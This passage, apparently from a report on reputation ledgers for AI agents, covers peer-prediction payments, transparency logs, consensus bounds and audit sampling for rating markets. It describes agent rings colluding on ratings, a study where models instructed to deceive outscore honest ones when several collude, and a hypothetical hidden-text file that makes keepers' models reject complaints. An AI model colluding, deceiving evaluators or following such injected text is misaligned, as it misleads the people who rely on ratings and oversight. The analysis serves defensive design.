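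Their first theorem says that for every such rule, there are circumstances in which honesty is not the best equilibrium for all the raters. The proof is short. Take two patterns of observations, either of which the rule could get raters to report truthfully, and suppose one pays better than the other. The rule sees only reports, so it can't know what the raters were looking at. Now consider a market in which the quality of the books follows the worse-paid pattern and the tidiness of the spreadsheet follows the better-paid one. Raters there earn more by reporting on tidiness. (If no pattern pays better than another, honesty doesn't come out ahead to begin with.)

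The second theorem adds the cost of effort and reaches a stronger conclusion, that no payment rule of this kcan exclude the possibility of a market where every rater is better off if nobody checks the books. Suppose quality and tidiness now follow the same pattern, so that truthful reports about either earn 0.18. If checking the books costs the equivalent of 0.05 and glancing at the spreadsheet is free, raters who check keep 0.13 and raters who glance keep the full 0.18.

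Honesty does not always lose under these theorems. In some markets, raters will agree most on quality, by a wide enough margin to cover the effort of checking it. A better-paid equilibrium also does no harm if the raters never find it. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which participants reported truthfully, and one from 2014 in which they colluded on uninformative reports. In that study, participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. Kong and colleagues note that the task took little effort and that nobody had told the participants that honesty could be an equilibrium.

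Agents may find the wrong equilibrium more easily than people do. If they run on the same model, they will tend to notice the same things, so they could all start rewarding tidy spreadsheets without communicating. They might even settle on a feature that matters to agents, such as how quickly the bookkeeping agent replies or how easily other software can read its files. The ratings would then be consistent and useful to agents, but the café owner couldn't use them to judge whether her tax return was right.

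### Payments that resist a limited coalition

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, asked what a designer could achieve with more knowledge of the market and some limit on who colludes. In their running example, a client believes that 80% of plumbers are good, and that clients are satisfied with 90% of good plumbers' jobs and 15% of bad plumbers' jobs. The registry pays the client only if its report matches another client's report on the same plumber, at $1.54 for a positive match and $2.62 for a negative one. Whether or not the client was satisfied, it expects to earn $1 more by telling the truth than by lying, as long as the other client is honest.

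Honest clients earn about $1.40 each on average under this scheme, but they get $2.62 each if they all agree to give every plumber a negative report. The scheme pays more for negative reports to make complaining worthwhile, and this also makes false complaints the most profitable thing for clients to agree on.

Their remedy relies on honest clients sometimes disagreeing, since even good plumbers sometimes do a bad job. With at least four raters, the registry can pay for a report when all but one of the other raters agree with it, pay nothing when it matches all the others, and pay a little when it contradicts all the others. If everyone else gives blind praise, a rater then earns more by submitting a negative report. Honesty becomes the only equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy, leaving aside strategies that involve chance.

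This protection depends on what the colluders can do. If they can take different roles, with some always saying "good" and the rest always saying "bad", every payment scheme has at least one dishonest equilibrium. The designer can still pay some of the colluders less in that equilibrium than they would earn by being honest, which should make the coalition hard to form if its members can't compensate one another.

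Colluders who compare notes before reporting are harder to stop. Suppose a rater has learned that exactly three of the others will say "good". To make this rater honest, the scheme has to pay more for "good" than for "bad" if the rater's own job went well, and less if it went badly. But the payment depends only on the reports, and the other reports are the same in both cases, so the scheme can't do both. Agents can easily message one another between finishing a job and rating it. On a public ledger without blind ratings they may not need to, because they can read the earlier reports.

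No scheme works if all the raters collude and can pay one another, because they will choose whichever reports earn the most money in total and split it. The 12-agent ring around the bookkeeping agent can do this, since its members are the only raters and can pay one another.

Jurca and Faltings get a better result for markets in which some raters are sure to be honest. If fewer than half of the raters collude and the colluders can't pay one another, the designer can usually set payments that make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders do. In 5,000 randomly generated markets, this protection cost almost nothing extra when colluders made up less than a third of the raters. Beyond a third, the cost rose so steeply that most schemes became impractical. If more than half collude, no payments can give this protection.

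They also considered a single operator with many identities. In theory, one honest report is enough to keep such an operator honest, even if it controls all the others. The payment scheme treats the operator's reports as one forecast of the honest report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, so the operator expects to earn the most by revealing how many of its identities had a good experience. In this case, the cost rises steeply once the operator controls more than half of the reports. The model also assumes that each identity has its own experience of the service, but the owner of 140 wallets on ERC-8004 may never have bought anything with them.

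The designer has to know a great deal for this to work. Jurca and Faltings assume the designer knows how common good and bad providers are and how often each kind satisfies its clients, and that every rater shares these beliefs. The designer must also know how much raters could gain by lying, so that it can pay them more than that. In theory it must know the number of colluders too, because a scheme built to resist a large coalition may not resist a smaller one, though Jurca and Faltings expect that it would in practice. The raters outside the coalition also have to be honest even when lying would pay them better, though the designer doesn't have to know which raters these are.

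Those are facts about the market and its participants. Colluding raters could falsify any estimate of them that relies only on the ratings. The scheme can support a guarantee for the café owner only if someone outside the network has established, say, that at least two thirds of the raters are independent and honest.

### Peer prediction with language models

In January 2026 Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI models themselves. Their aim was to evaluate and train models that are too capable for the available judges to assess. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate and usually much smaller model, called the expert, then tries to predict one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant that supplied the help gets a score equal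 to the improvement:

score = log P(target's answer, given the helper's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the helper's answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the helper scores ln 4, or about 1.39. Every participant takes a turn as helper and as target, and the method adds up its scores. It works on whole written answers, typically 300 to 1,000 words long, not just the final choice. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so an informative answer should help predict even mistaken answers.

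Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. When everyone is honest, the expected score measures how much one participant's answer reveals about another's. Distorting an answer can only reduce what it reveals about the others' answers, so it can't raise the participant's score. This proof assumes that all the models share the same expectations. A second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when they don't, if there are enough participants and experts and they are a representative mix.

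These theorems are consistent with the earlier negative results. Swapping labels loses no information, so it would earn the same payment as honesty here too. The model also gives each participant one private answer to report or distort. Participants can't ignore the question and coordinate on some other feature, the possibility that Gao and colleagues introduced.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost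 accuracy without using the correct answers. It also worked better than training on grades from a model acting as a judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The evaluation results are more surprising because peer prediction worked better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A witness adds little when the juror understands the case and can mostly work out the answer alone. A juror who doesn't understand it has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps much more and lies do much more damage. The same trend appeared with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned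 to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

People outside an agent network, such as a consumer group, could run an expert this small on their own computer and calculate the scores themselves, so they wouldn't have to trust whichever agents do the scoring.

But the method was not always reliable. When Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model question by question, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on which models served as expert and participants. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Bookkeeping involves both arithmetic and knowledge of tax rules, so it's hard to say which of these correlations is the better guide to how the method would work there. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the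 results may not apply to the much more capable agents now in use.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, but not participants that collude. They also tested four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, instructing one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants. When two or three were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher than the honest participants.

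A weaker expert, with 360 million parameters, did better. Honesty still scored higher when the participants were evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues also checked what would happen if only one participant changed its behaviour. With this expert, honesty was the better choice overall in every mix of honest and deceptive participants. So an honest minority may sometimes still have an incentive to be honest, but nobody has proved under what conditions.

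The deceivers in these tests weren't working together, either. Each was told to give a false but convincing answer, but they had no instructions to agree on one. If a ring settled on a shared false story, its members' answers would be much easier to predict from one another, and the score rewards that predictability.

### What the agreement is about

Peer prediction can make raters look at something and report it consistently, but it can't determine what they look at. It is still useful because it removes the reward for careless ratings and blind praise, at least when most raters are independent.

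Suppose the café owner hires an analyst who can read every report on the ledger but none of the books. The analyst finds that two raters agree 68% of the time when they rate the same job, and their ratings match 50% of the time when they rate different jobs. Honest raters who are right 80% of the time would produce these numbers. So would raters who swap the labels, and so would raters who judge how tidy the spreadsheets are and sometimes disagree. More reports of the same kind would only make the 68% estimate more precise. To find out which group wrote the ratings, someone has to open the books for some of the jobs and compare them with the ratings.

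## Who can write, order and remove entries

An accountant can check the books for some of the bookkeeping agent's jobs and compare them with the ratings on the ledger. The comparison is of little use if somebody removed the complaints first, or if clients see a different list than the accountant does. So the café owner also has to ask who controls the ledger.

A ledger can have any of four properties without the others. It is unaltered if no entry has changed since somebody posted it. It is complete if nobody has left out an entry that belongs there. It is consistent if every reader, such as the café owner's agent or the accountant, gets the same list. It is true if its entries are accurate, for example if the books that earned a 96 balanced. People who call a ledger "tamper-proof" usually mean only that it is unaltered.

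### What signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees establish

When a client's agent signs a report with its private key, anyone can use the matching public key to check that the private key's holder signed exactly that text. The check fails if the ledger's keeper changes a rating from 20 to 95, but the keeper can still delete the whole report.

A hash chain makes deletions visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and for a good one nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint covers the one before it:

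hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁).

Suppose the registry has 140 entries and the café owner's agent saves the latest fingerprint, h₁₄₀. If the keeper later deletes entry 57, every later fingerprint changes and the last one no longer matches the saved h₁₄₀. The deletion can be detected only because somebody outside saved the old fingerprint, since the keeper can quickly recompute the rest of the chain. From 1995, the timestamping company Surety printed a fingerprint of its records in the *New York Times* every week, so that readers would have copies it couldn't alter.

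Checking a chain means going through all the entries. A Merkle tree is faster because it combines fingerprints in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. If F1 to F7 are the entries' fingerprints, then

F12 = H(F1, F2), F34 = H(F3, F4), F56 = H(F5, F6),

F1234 = H(F12, F34), F567 = H(F56, F7),

root = H(F1234, F567).

Suppose entry 4 is a complaint, and a reader who has the root wants to know whether the complaint is in the log. The reader gets the complaint, F3, F12 and F567 from the log. The reader computes F4 from the complaint, combines it with F3 to get F34, combines that with F12 to get F1234, and then adds F567 in the same way. If the result equals the root, the complaint is in the log. For the 122,798 feedback records on Base, this kind of proof, called an inclusion proof, would take 17 fingerprints, or 544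 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. A reader who saved the root when there were four entries has F1234. The log sends F567, and the reader checks whether the two combine to give the new root. If they do, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

None of this reveals a complaint that the keeper refused to accept, because the complaint never entered the tree and every proof still passes. Search results can also omit a complaint that was accepted. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, published by a project that develops open-source log software, warns that a log can't prove it has returned every entry matching a search. If the café owner's agent asks for all complaints about the bookkeeper, the log can return only three of the five, each with a valid proof. An outside checker therefore has to download every entry or rely on a verifiable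 map, a different data structure that can prove a search result is complete.

The proofs don't show that an entry is true, either. "Lies can also be recorded in logs" (Transparency.dev). Some logs contain claims that an outsider can test. For example, one log of firmware records the source code and tools used to build each release, so anyone can rebuild the release and compare the result with the published version. An outsider can't check an agent's score of 96 for bookkeeping this way.

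### Agreement among record-keepers

If one keeper holds the ledger, everyone depends on that keeper. The usual alternative is for many keepers to hold their own copies and vote on each new batch of entries. Some keepers may crash, and others may lie, for instance by telling half the group one thing and half another. Computer scientists call arbitrary misbehaviour like this a Byzantine fault.

With n keepers, of whom up to f are faulty, agreement requires

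n ≥ 3f + 1.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved a version of this bound in 1980. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed that the bound still applies when keepers sign their messages, if the network can delay messages unpredictably.

If up to f of the n keepers are faulty, the group can't wait for more than n − f votes, because the faulty keepers may never answer. If two conflicting batches each get n − f votes, at least n − 2f keepers must have voted for both. An honest keeper votes for only one, so the conflict is impossible if n − 2f is greater than f, which means n must be greater than 3f.

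A group of 100 keepers can tolerate 33 faulty ones if approving a batch takes 67 votes. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 keepers, so at least one shared keeper is honest and won't vote for two conflicting batches. But 34 dishonest keepers can get two conflicting batches approved. They can show one batch to 33 honest keepers and the other batch to the remaining 33, then vote for both, so that each gets 67 votes.

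If each keeper had one vote, an operator could win by registering more keepers, so many blockchains, including Ethereum, weight votes by the money each keeper has staked. The faulty keepers must then hold less than a third of the total stake. An operator gains no voting power by splitting its stake among a hundred names, but a few rich keepers can exceed the limit by themselves, for example if ten of the 100 keepers hold 40% of the stake.

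Stakes also make some attacks expensive. If Ethereum's keepers finalise two conflicting histories, keepers with at least a third of the stake must have signed both, and the protocol can use their signatures as evidence to destroy their stakes. It can't punish a keeper this way for leaving out a complaint, because the omission leaves no incriminating signature.

Agents in the ERC-8004 registry don't need to be the ones who vote on entries. They write to blockchains that other parties keep, which is an advantage over a ledger run by a committee of its own members. The arrangement differs from chain to chain. Base, which holds most of the feedback, launched in 2023 with one company, Coinbase, deciding the order of transactions. If Coinbase ignores a user's transaction, the user can submit it through Ethereum, which is slower.

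### Sixty keepers with one model

The bound on how many keepers fail at the same time is reassuring only if they fail for separate reasons. Suppose each of 100 keepers has a 1% chance of mishandling an entry. If their failures are independent, the chance that more than 33 mishandle it is less than one in 10⁴⁰. If 60 of them run the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is one in 100.

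Keepers can check signatures and count votes without a language model, but they might use one to decide whether a complaint is genuine or spam. A single trick could then work on all 60. For example, the bookkeeping agent's operator could post a file with hidden text that causes the model to reject complaints about the agent. The 60 would then need only seven of the other 40 keepers to vote with them.

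Keepers that share a model, an operator, a hosting company or a source of software updates should count as one bloc under the bound, and no bloc should have more than 33 of the 100 votes. Ethereum's developers have long encouraged keepers to run a variety of client programs for this reason. An outsider can't confirm this variety from the votes, because 60 keepers that run one model look the same on the ledger as 60 that run several.

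### What a coalition above the threshold can do

The easiest thing a coalition can do is exclude complaints. If 34 of 100 keepers refuse to approve any batch that contains a complaint about the bookkeeping agent, the other 66 are one vote short of the 67 needed. They have to leave the complaint out or let the ledger stop. With 33 or fewer, dishonest keepers can only cause delays. If there are 33 and each turn's proposer is chosen at random, it takes about one and a half turns on average to reach an honest keeper who will include the complaint.

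A coalition of 67 can rewrite recent entries. For example, it can approve a new version of yesterday's entries that leaves out the complaints, and every signature and fingerprint in that version will be valid. A client that was offline yesterday can't tell which version came first. The coalition can't forge a report signed with someone else's key, but it can drop real reports and add as many of its own as it likes.

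If the ledger's software also computes the scores, 67 keepers can adopt an update that ignores complaints about privacy, without touching a single entry.

If most of a ledger's participants agree, they can change its outcomes, as happened on Ethereum in 2016. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The next month, most of the network adopted new software that moved the money to a program from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic. The recovery depended on most participants siding with the victims. A coalition of agents could use the same power to protect one of its own members.

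### Transparency logs

One operator may run an entire transparency log, but the log publishes enough evidence for outsiders to catch the operator cheating. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) presents such logs as a way to detect problems, which users must then respond to themselves.

The best-known precedent is Certificate Transparency. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm that a website belongs to a particular domain. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google, which let attackers impersonate Google's sites. Google engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates.

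A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed promise to publish it by a deadline. Browsers can refuse certificates that come without such promises. Domain owners, or services acting for them, watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. If the log misses the deadline, anyone who holds the promise can use it as evidence against the log. A false certificate can be in use for up to twice the permitted delay before it can be audited, or 48 hours if the delay is the usual 24.

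Two features of this system would be hard to copy for ratings. First, every certificate names a domain, and the domain's owner can tell whether the certificate is false. The café owner could also tell whether a report about her own books is false, but few people can judge the other 139 reports.

Certificates have to be in a log to be useful, because a browser can reject one that isn't. The people who want to use them therefore also want to log them. But the agent that keeps the ledger benefits if complaints are missing, and a client can't react to a complaint it has never seen.

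A registry could partly fix this by logging each job before it starts. If the ledger contained 150 jobs and 140 ratings, everyone could see that ten ratings were missing and ask those clients what happened. This would not help the café's customers, who have no job to log. They could send their complaints to several logs with different operators, but clients would need to read every log.

### The Agent Name Service

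The Agent Name Service, which links agents to web domains, is applying this approach to AI agents. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, took it on in November with support from 11 organisations.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April 2026 draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, describes how such a service would work. A registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain, issues a certificate for that version of the agent, and sends a signed record to a transparency log. Every change to the agent's software is supposed to get a new version number and a new entry. The log provides inclusion and consistency proofs, and regularly publishes its root on a separate public ledger to establish when each entry existed.

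The café owner's agent can see when the bookkeeping agent's operator declared each new version, but it can't see undeclared changes. The draft leaves for future work how to prove which software is actually running. The log doesn't include ratings, which independent scoring services would compute from the log and other data.

Courtney and colleagues say that the other components could detect tampering by any single one, unless the registration authority and the log's operator collude. The same company may run both. Publishing the root elsewhere stops such a company from backdating or rewriting entries, but the company can still record a false registration today or decline to record a true one.

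### What an outside witness adds

An operator can also keep two versions of its log, showing the accountant one with the complaints and the café owner's agent one without them. Each version has its own root, and its proofs are valid against that root. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this can get around Certificate Transparency's checks, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

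Newer systems add witnesses, which the software engineer Filippo Valsorda counts among the main differences from Certificate Transparency. A witness stores the last root it received from a log and signs a new root only if the log provides a valid consistency proof between the two. Readers accept only roots with enough witness signatures.

If a consumer agency runs one honest witness and every reader insists on its signature, the operator can no longer delete or reorder entries that the agency has signed for, even by colluding with all the other witnesses. The operator also can't show the accountant and the café owner's agent conflicting histories, because the agency will sign only one. At most, one of them will see an older version without the latest entries, which they can discover by comparing dates.

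This gives a lot of protection for very little work, because the agency doesn't have to understand bookkeeping or read any ratings, and a small computer can do the checking. It is also a guarantee in the strict sense, though it limits tampering with the record rather than harm to people.

A witness's signature gives readers less assurance if they don't all require the same witness. As a contributor to the Sigsum mailing list (2022) explained, it shows only that this witness has not been given conflicting versions of the log. A witness's first signature on a log shows even less, because the witness has no earlier root to compare. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends requiring signatures from N of M witnesses. Any two groups of N share at least 2N − M witnesses, so readers are safe from conflicting versions if fewer than 2N − M witnesses are dishonest. With 15 witnesses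 and ten required signatures, up to four can be dishonest.

These witnesses have to be independent too. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers built for witnessing, but that a single team is behind the whole network. It wants more organisations to run witnesses. It lists test versions of its own public witnesses and says a production version is in preparation.

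A witness can't add a complaint that the operator never accepted, and it doesn't check whether entries are true. If the log records 140 false ratings in the right order, an honest witness will sign it. The agency could do more by accepting complaints itself and refusing to sign until they appear in the log. Readers would then reject the new, unsigned roots, which would give the operator a strong reason to add the complaints. But the agency could then halt the ledger, and it would need staff to keep out false complaints.

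### Who judges disputes

A deposit deters misconduct only if someone can order the agent to forfeit it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has posted $500 and has no future business to lose, and evidence of misconduct has a 90% chance of reaching a panel of judges. If the judges are always right, the deposit deters misconduct worth up to $450 to the agent.

Now suppose the judges are three agents drawn at random from a large pool, and a coalition that protects the bookkeeping agent makes up a share c of the pool. The coalition has a majority on the panel with probability

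c²(3 − 2c).

If a coalition controls 20% of the pool of judges, it has about a 10% chance of holding a majority on a three-judge panel, and the deposit still deters cheating for gains of up to $403. That limit falls to $292 if the coalition controls 40% of the pool, and to $158 if it controls 60%. A larger panel raises the limit if the coalition has less than half the pool and lowers it if it has more. With 15 judges and a coalition of 60%, the limit is about $96.

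The coalition can also use its majority to take deposits from honest competitors. Judges have more reason to do this if they keep part of what they confiscate, so forfeited money should go to the victim or to someone outside the pool. The coalition could also control an appeal panel drawn from the same agents.

A token-weighted vote doesn't exclude voters with a stake in the result, and they can approve a false one. In March 2025, holders of a token called UMA voted on a disputed bet on the site Polymarket about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US. According to press reports, one holder cast about a quarter of the votes. The bet, on which about $7 million had been traded, paid out as if the deal had been agreed, although it had not.

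If the final appeal goes to a human court or arbitrator, the coalition can delay a ruling but can't decide it. The arbitrator also needs control of the deposit, because a ruling against the bookkeeping agent has no effect if the program holding the $500 accepts instructions only from the agents' panel.

### Who can overrule the registry

The existing systems differ in who can cancel an entry, hear an objection or change the rules.

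| | ERC-8004 | Agent Name Service | Certificate Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cancel something | The rater can flag its own feedback as withdrawn | The registration authority can hide or revoke an agent | The issuing authority can revoke a certificate |
| Does the old entry remain? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where to take an objection | Nowhere, but anyone can append a reply | Not yet settled | The issuing authority, then the makers of browsers' trust lists |
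| Who can change the rules | The standard's drafters, scoring services, and anyone who holds an upgrade key | A steering committee, for the specification | Browser makers, by choosing which logs and authorities to accept |

ERC-8004 gives no one the job of hearing appeals, so nobody can overrule a competitor that posts a rating of zero for work it never bought. Nobody can overrule an honest critic either. ERC-8004 also doesn't take deposits, so a dishonest rater has none to forfeit.

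Whoever holds a registry's upgrade key can replace the rules for who may write, withdraw or read feedback. Code on a blockchain normally can't change, but developers often put a second program in front of it that passes requests to whichever version the key's holder selects. Before relying on a blockchain registry, a client should find out whether an upgrade key exists, who holds it, and whether there is a waiting period before changes take effect.

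The Agent Name Service gives more power to one party, the registration authority, which can tell directories to stop listing an agent if outside monitors report that it no longer matches its entry. Courtney and colleagues require the authority to have reports from more than one monitor and to check the evidence itself. Delisting an agent is reversible, although revoking it is not. The log records what the authority did, so an operator whose agent is wrongly delisted can at least prove that it happened. But the draft leaves dispute arbitration to a future document. The project has a steering committee for escalated decisions, but so far these concern technical direction and governance.

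Certificate Transparency has the clearest outside authority, because browser makers can stop accepting a log or certificate authority that misbehaves, and neither can outvote them. Large buyers, payment companies or insurers could take this role for agents by refusing to deal through a registry that loses complaints. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, several such organisations would have to act separately or agree on a standard.

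### When the cryptography weakens

All these proofs assume that nobody can forge a signature or find two texts with the same fingerprint. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

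Ledger operators can't tell from Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements whether their ledgers are affected. Ethereum relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and the Agent Name Service draft uses them by default, though it requires support for changing algorithms. These signatures are not among the post-quantum standards, so the companies' assurance doesn't cover them, but neither company has said they are weak. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses they found have always existed, so a ledger can pass every check for years while someone who knows of a flaw can forge entries.

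If signatures became forgeable, an attacker could post praise or complaints in any agent's name. Older entries would be safer if witnesses had saved the log's root before then, because inserting a new entry under an old root would also require breaking the hash function. If the hash function failed, a keeper might be able to swap one entry for another without changing the root.

Replacing a ledger's algorithms also creates an opportunity for abuse. Laurie and colleagues explain that a certificate log can't change its algorithms while it is running, so its operator has to freeze it, start a new one and resubmit the certificates that are still needed. Certificates expire, so fewer need to be moved as time passes. But an agent's reputation may depend on years of ratings, and whoever moves them to the new ledger could omit the complaints.

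The simplest protection is for people outside the network to keep full copies of the ledger, made before anything goes wrong. Comparing two copies line by line requires no cryptography. The ERC-8004 feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base is small enough for a consumer group to store on an ordinary laptop.

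## How much checking by humans is needed

Suppose a consumer agency hires accountants to check the books for some of the bookkeeping agent's jobs. An accountant's hour costs far more than a rating, so the agency wants to check as few jobs as it can. The number it needs depends on the purpose of the checks. It has to check a certain share of all jobs to give every rater a reason to be honest, but a few hundred checks are enough to estimate how many ratings are false. However many of the ledger's entries the agency checks, it won't find complaints that were never recorded there.

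### Paying raters to agree with an accountant

Gao and colleagues, who proved that payments based on reports alone can't always make honesty the best-paid strategy, also studied a simple alternative. The agency checks a randomly chosen share of jobs and pays the rater more if its rating agrees with the accountant's. On all other jobs, it pays the rater the same amount whatever the rating.

Let c be what it costs a rater to open the books, p the chance of a check and W the fixed payment. When there is a check, a rater that reports what it found in the books expects to earn H, and a rater that never looked expects at most L. Averaged over all jobs, the two kinds of rater earn

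honest: pH + (1 − p)W − c,

careless: pL + (1 − p)W.

The fixed payment is the same in both lines, so honesty pays if p(H − L) is at least c. With Δ for H − L, the lowest check rate that works is

p = c/Δ.

If opening the books costs ten cents and honesty earns an extra $1 when there is a check, the agency has to check 10% of jobs, or only 1% if honesty earns an extra $10.

In the earlier example, half the jobs are faulty and raters judge 80% of them correctly. If accountants judge 95% correctly, an honest rater agrees with the accountant on 77% of jobs, while a rater that always says "fine" agrees on 50%. A prize of $3.70 for agreeing therefore gives a Δ of about $1. Rating by invoice number paid best under peer prediction, but here it also produces agreement only half the time, because the accountant doesn't rate that way.

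A rater's reward doesn't depend on what other raters say, so the rater does best by being honest, whatever the others do, unless someone rewards it for lying. This is stronger than an equilibrium in which honesty is best only if most other raters are honest. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system built this way worked well over three years in a large class.

Larger prizes let the agency check far fewer jobs. Honest raters average about 29 cents in prizes per rating whether the agency offers $3.70 on 10% of jobs or $37 on 1%. If an accountant charges $50 to check a job, checking 10% of jobs adds an average of $5 per job, while checking 1% adds 50 cents. The bookkeeping agent makes only $2 on each job, so this market could probably afford 50 cents but not $5. The prizes should come out of a fee on every job. Otherwise, operators could hire their own agents and collect prizes for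 rating those jobs honestly.

The formula also assumes that raters respond to the check rate, but people don't always. In a 2002 field experiment by Daniel Nagin and colleagues, summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, many employees shirked more when they were monitored less, while a substantial proportion didn't react. AI raters may respond just as unevenly, since Yang and colleagues' merchants mostly ignored their falling ratings until they were told in a note to watch them.

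### Why peer prediction doesn't save checks

Gao and colleagues prove in their third theorem that, for the methods they studied, using accountants on some jobs and peer prediction on the rest doesn't reduce the checking needed. To make honesty the best equilibrium for every rater, the combination needs at least as many checks as the fixed payment needs to make honesty each rater's best choice whatever the others do.

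The invoice-number strategy shows why. Suppose the agency pays $3.70 for agreeing with the accountant on checked jobs, and $3.70 per point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on the others. Raters who go by the invoice number earn $1.85 per job either way. Honest raters earn $2.85 on checked jobs but only 67 cents on the rest, and they spend ten cents looking. Honesty pays better only if

2.85p + 0.67(1 − p) − 0.10 ≥ 1.85,

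which requires the agency to check about 59% of jobs. With a fixed payment it was 10%. Smaller peer payments bring the rate down towards 10%, but never below it. The agency has to outbid the reward that peer prediction offers for coordinating on the wrong thing.

The theorem applies to any rule under which raters would do at least as well by coordinating on something irrelevant, if there were no checks and looking took no effort. Gao and colleagues confirmed that methods from 12 papers meet this condition, assuming that the irrelevant feature takes no effort to observe, looks the same to everyone and takes each value equally often. They left out methods that need advance knowledge of the market, such as Jurca and Faltings's. They also counted only checks and treated rewards as free, which suits rewards given as grades better than rewards paid in dollars.

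Gao and colleagues describe one design, by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, in which peer comparison does let the accountants' work cover more raters. The design arranges raters in a tree. Accountants check the raters at the top, and each rater below is compared with one above it. If the top raters are honest, the next layer does best by being honest, and so on down. But every rater has to know its layer, and if a colluding group bribes one rater near the top, everyone below that rater has a reason to repeat the lie.

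### Adding a bribe

The formula so far covers laziness. It extends easily to bribery, though this step is not in Gao and colleagues' paper. If the bookkeeping agent pays a rater B to post a score of 100 without looking, the rater gains B and also saves c. Honesty then pays only if

p ≥ (c + B)/Δ.

With c at ten cents, the necessary check rates are:

| Bribe | Δ = $1 | Δ = $10 | Δ = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
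| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $2 (a refunded fee) | Impossible | 21% | 2.1% |
| $50 | Impossible | Impossible | 50.1% |

"Impossible" means the rater would take the bribe even if an accountant checked every job. This happens whenever c + B is greater than Δ, so the size of the bribe the agency can deter depends on how much it can pay an honest rater or take from a dishonest one. If a rater has a $10 deposit and an operator no court can find, the agency can take at most $10 from it.

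If the bookkeeping agent's operator also owns the rater, B is whatever the false rating is worth to the operator, even if the operator pays the rater nothing. An agent that wants access to an account with $20,000 in it could offer a rater $5,000, and at a check rate of 10%, Δ would have to be about $50,000 to prevent this. Few raters could pay such a penalty, and an agency that offered that much as a prize would give raters a strong reason to bribe the accountant. A bank's transfer limit is a much cheaper protection against theft on this scale than an honest rating.

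### What 300 checks can show

The agency may only want to know whether the registry's ratings are mostly true. If 1% of entries are false and it checks 300 at random, the chance that it finds at least one false entry is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If an agency checks 300 random entries in the registry and finds none that are false, it can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all entries are false. Those 300 checks are about as informative for a registry of a million entries as for one of ten thousand. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, the agency needs about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one.

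This calculation assumes that the accountant recognises every false rating. If accountants notice only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks falls to 78%. Accountants who are right 95% of the time will also wrongly dispute about 15 true ratings in those 300 checks, when only about three ratings are false. A second accountant should therefore check every disputed rating before anybody loses money over it.

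A sample large enough to measure the registry well may still be too small to deter bad ratings. Checking 300 of the 122,798 feedback records on Base gives each a 0.24% chance of being checked. If c is ten cents, Δ would have to be about $41 to deter carelessness, and much more to deter bribery.

The number of payments is a problem for deterrence too. Zhang and colleagues report that agents made more than 160 million payments through x402 in the year before June 2026. Checking 1% of them at ten minutes each would take about 150 people working full time. Most of these payments are for a few cents or less, so the agency should check a larger share of the jobs that give an agent access to bank accounts or personal data, and a smaller share of the rest.

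The agency also has to wait until the ratings are in before choosing which jobs to check, and it has to choose them using random numbers that agents can't predict. If the raters know the choice beforehand, they can be honest about those jobs and lie about the others.

### Drawing the sample from outside the ledger

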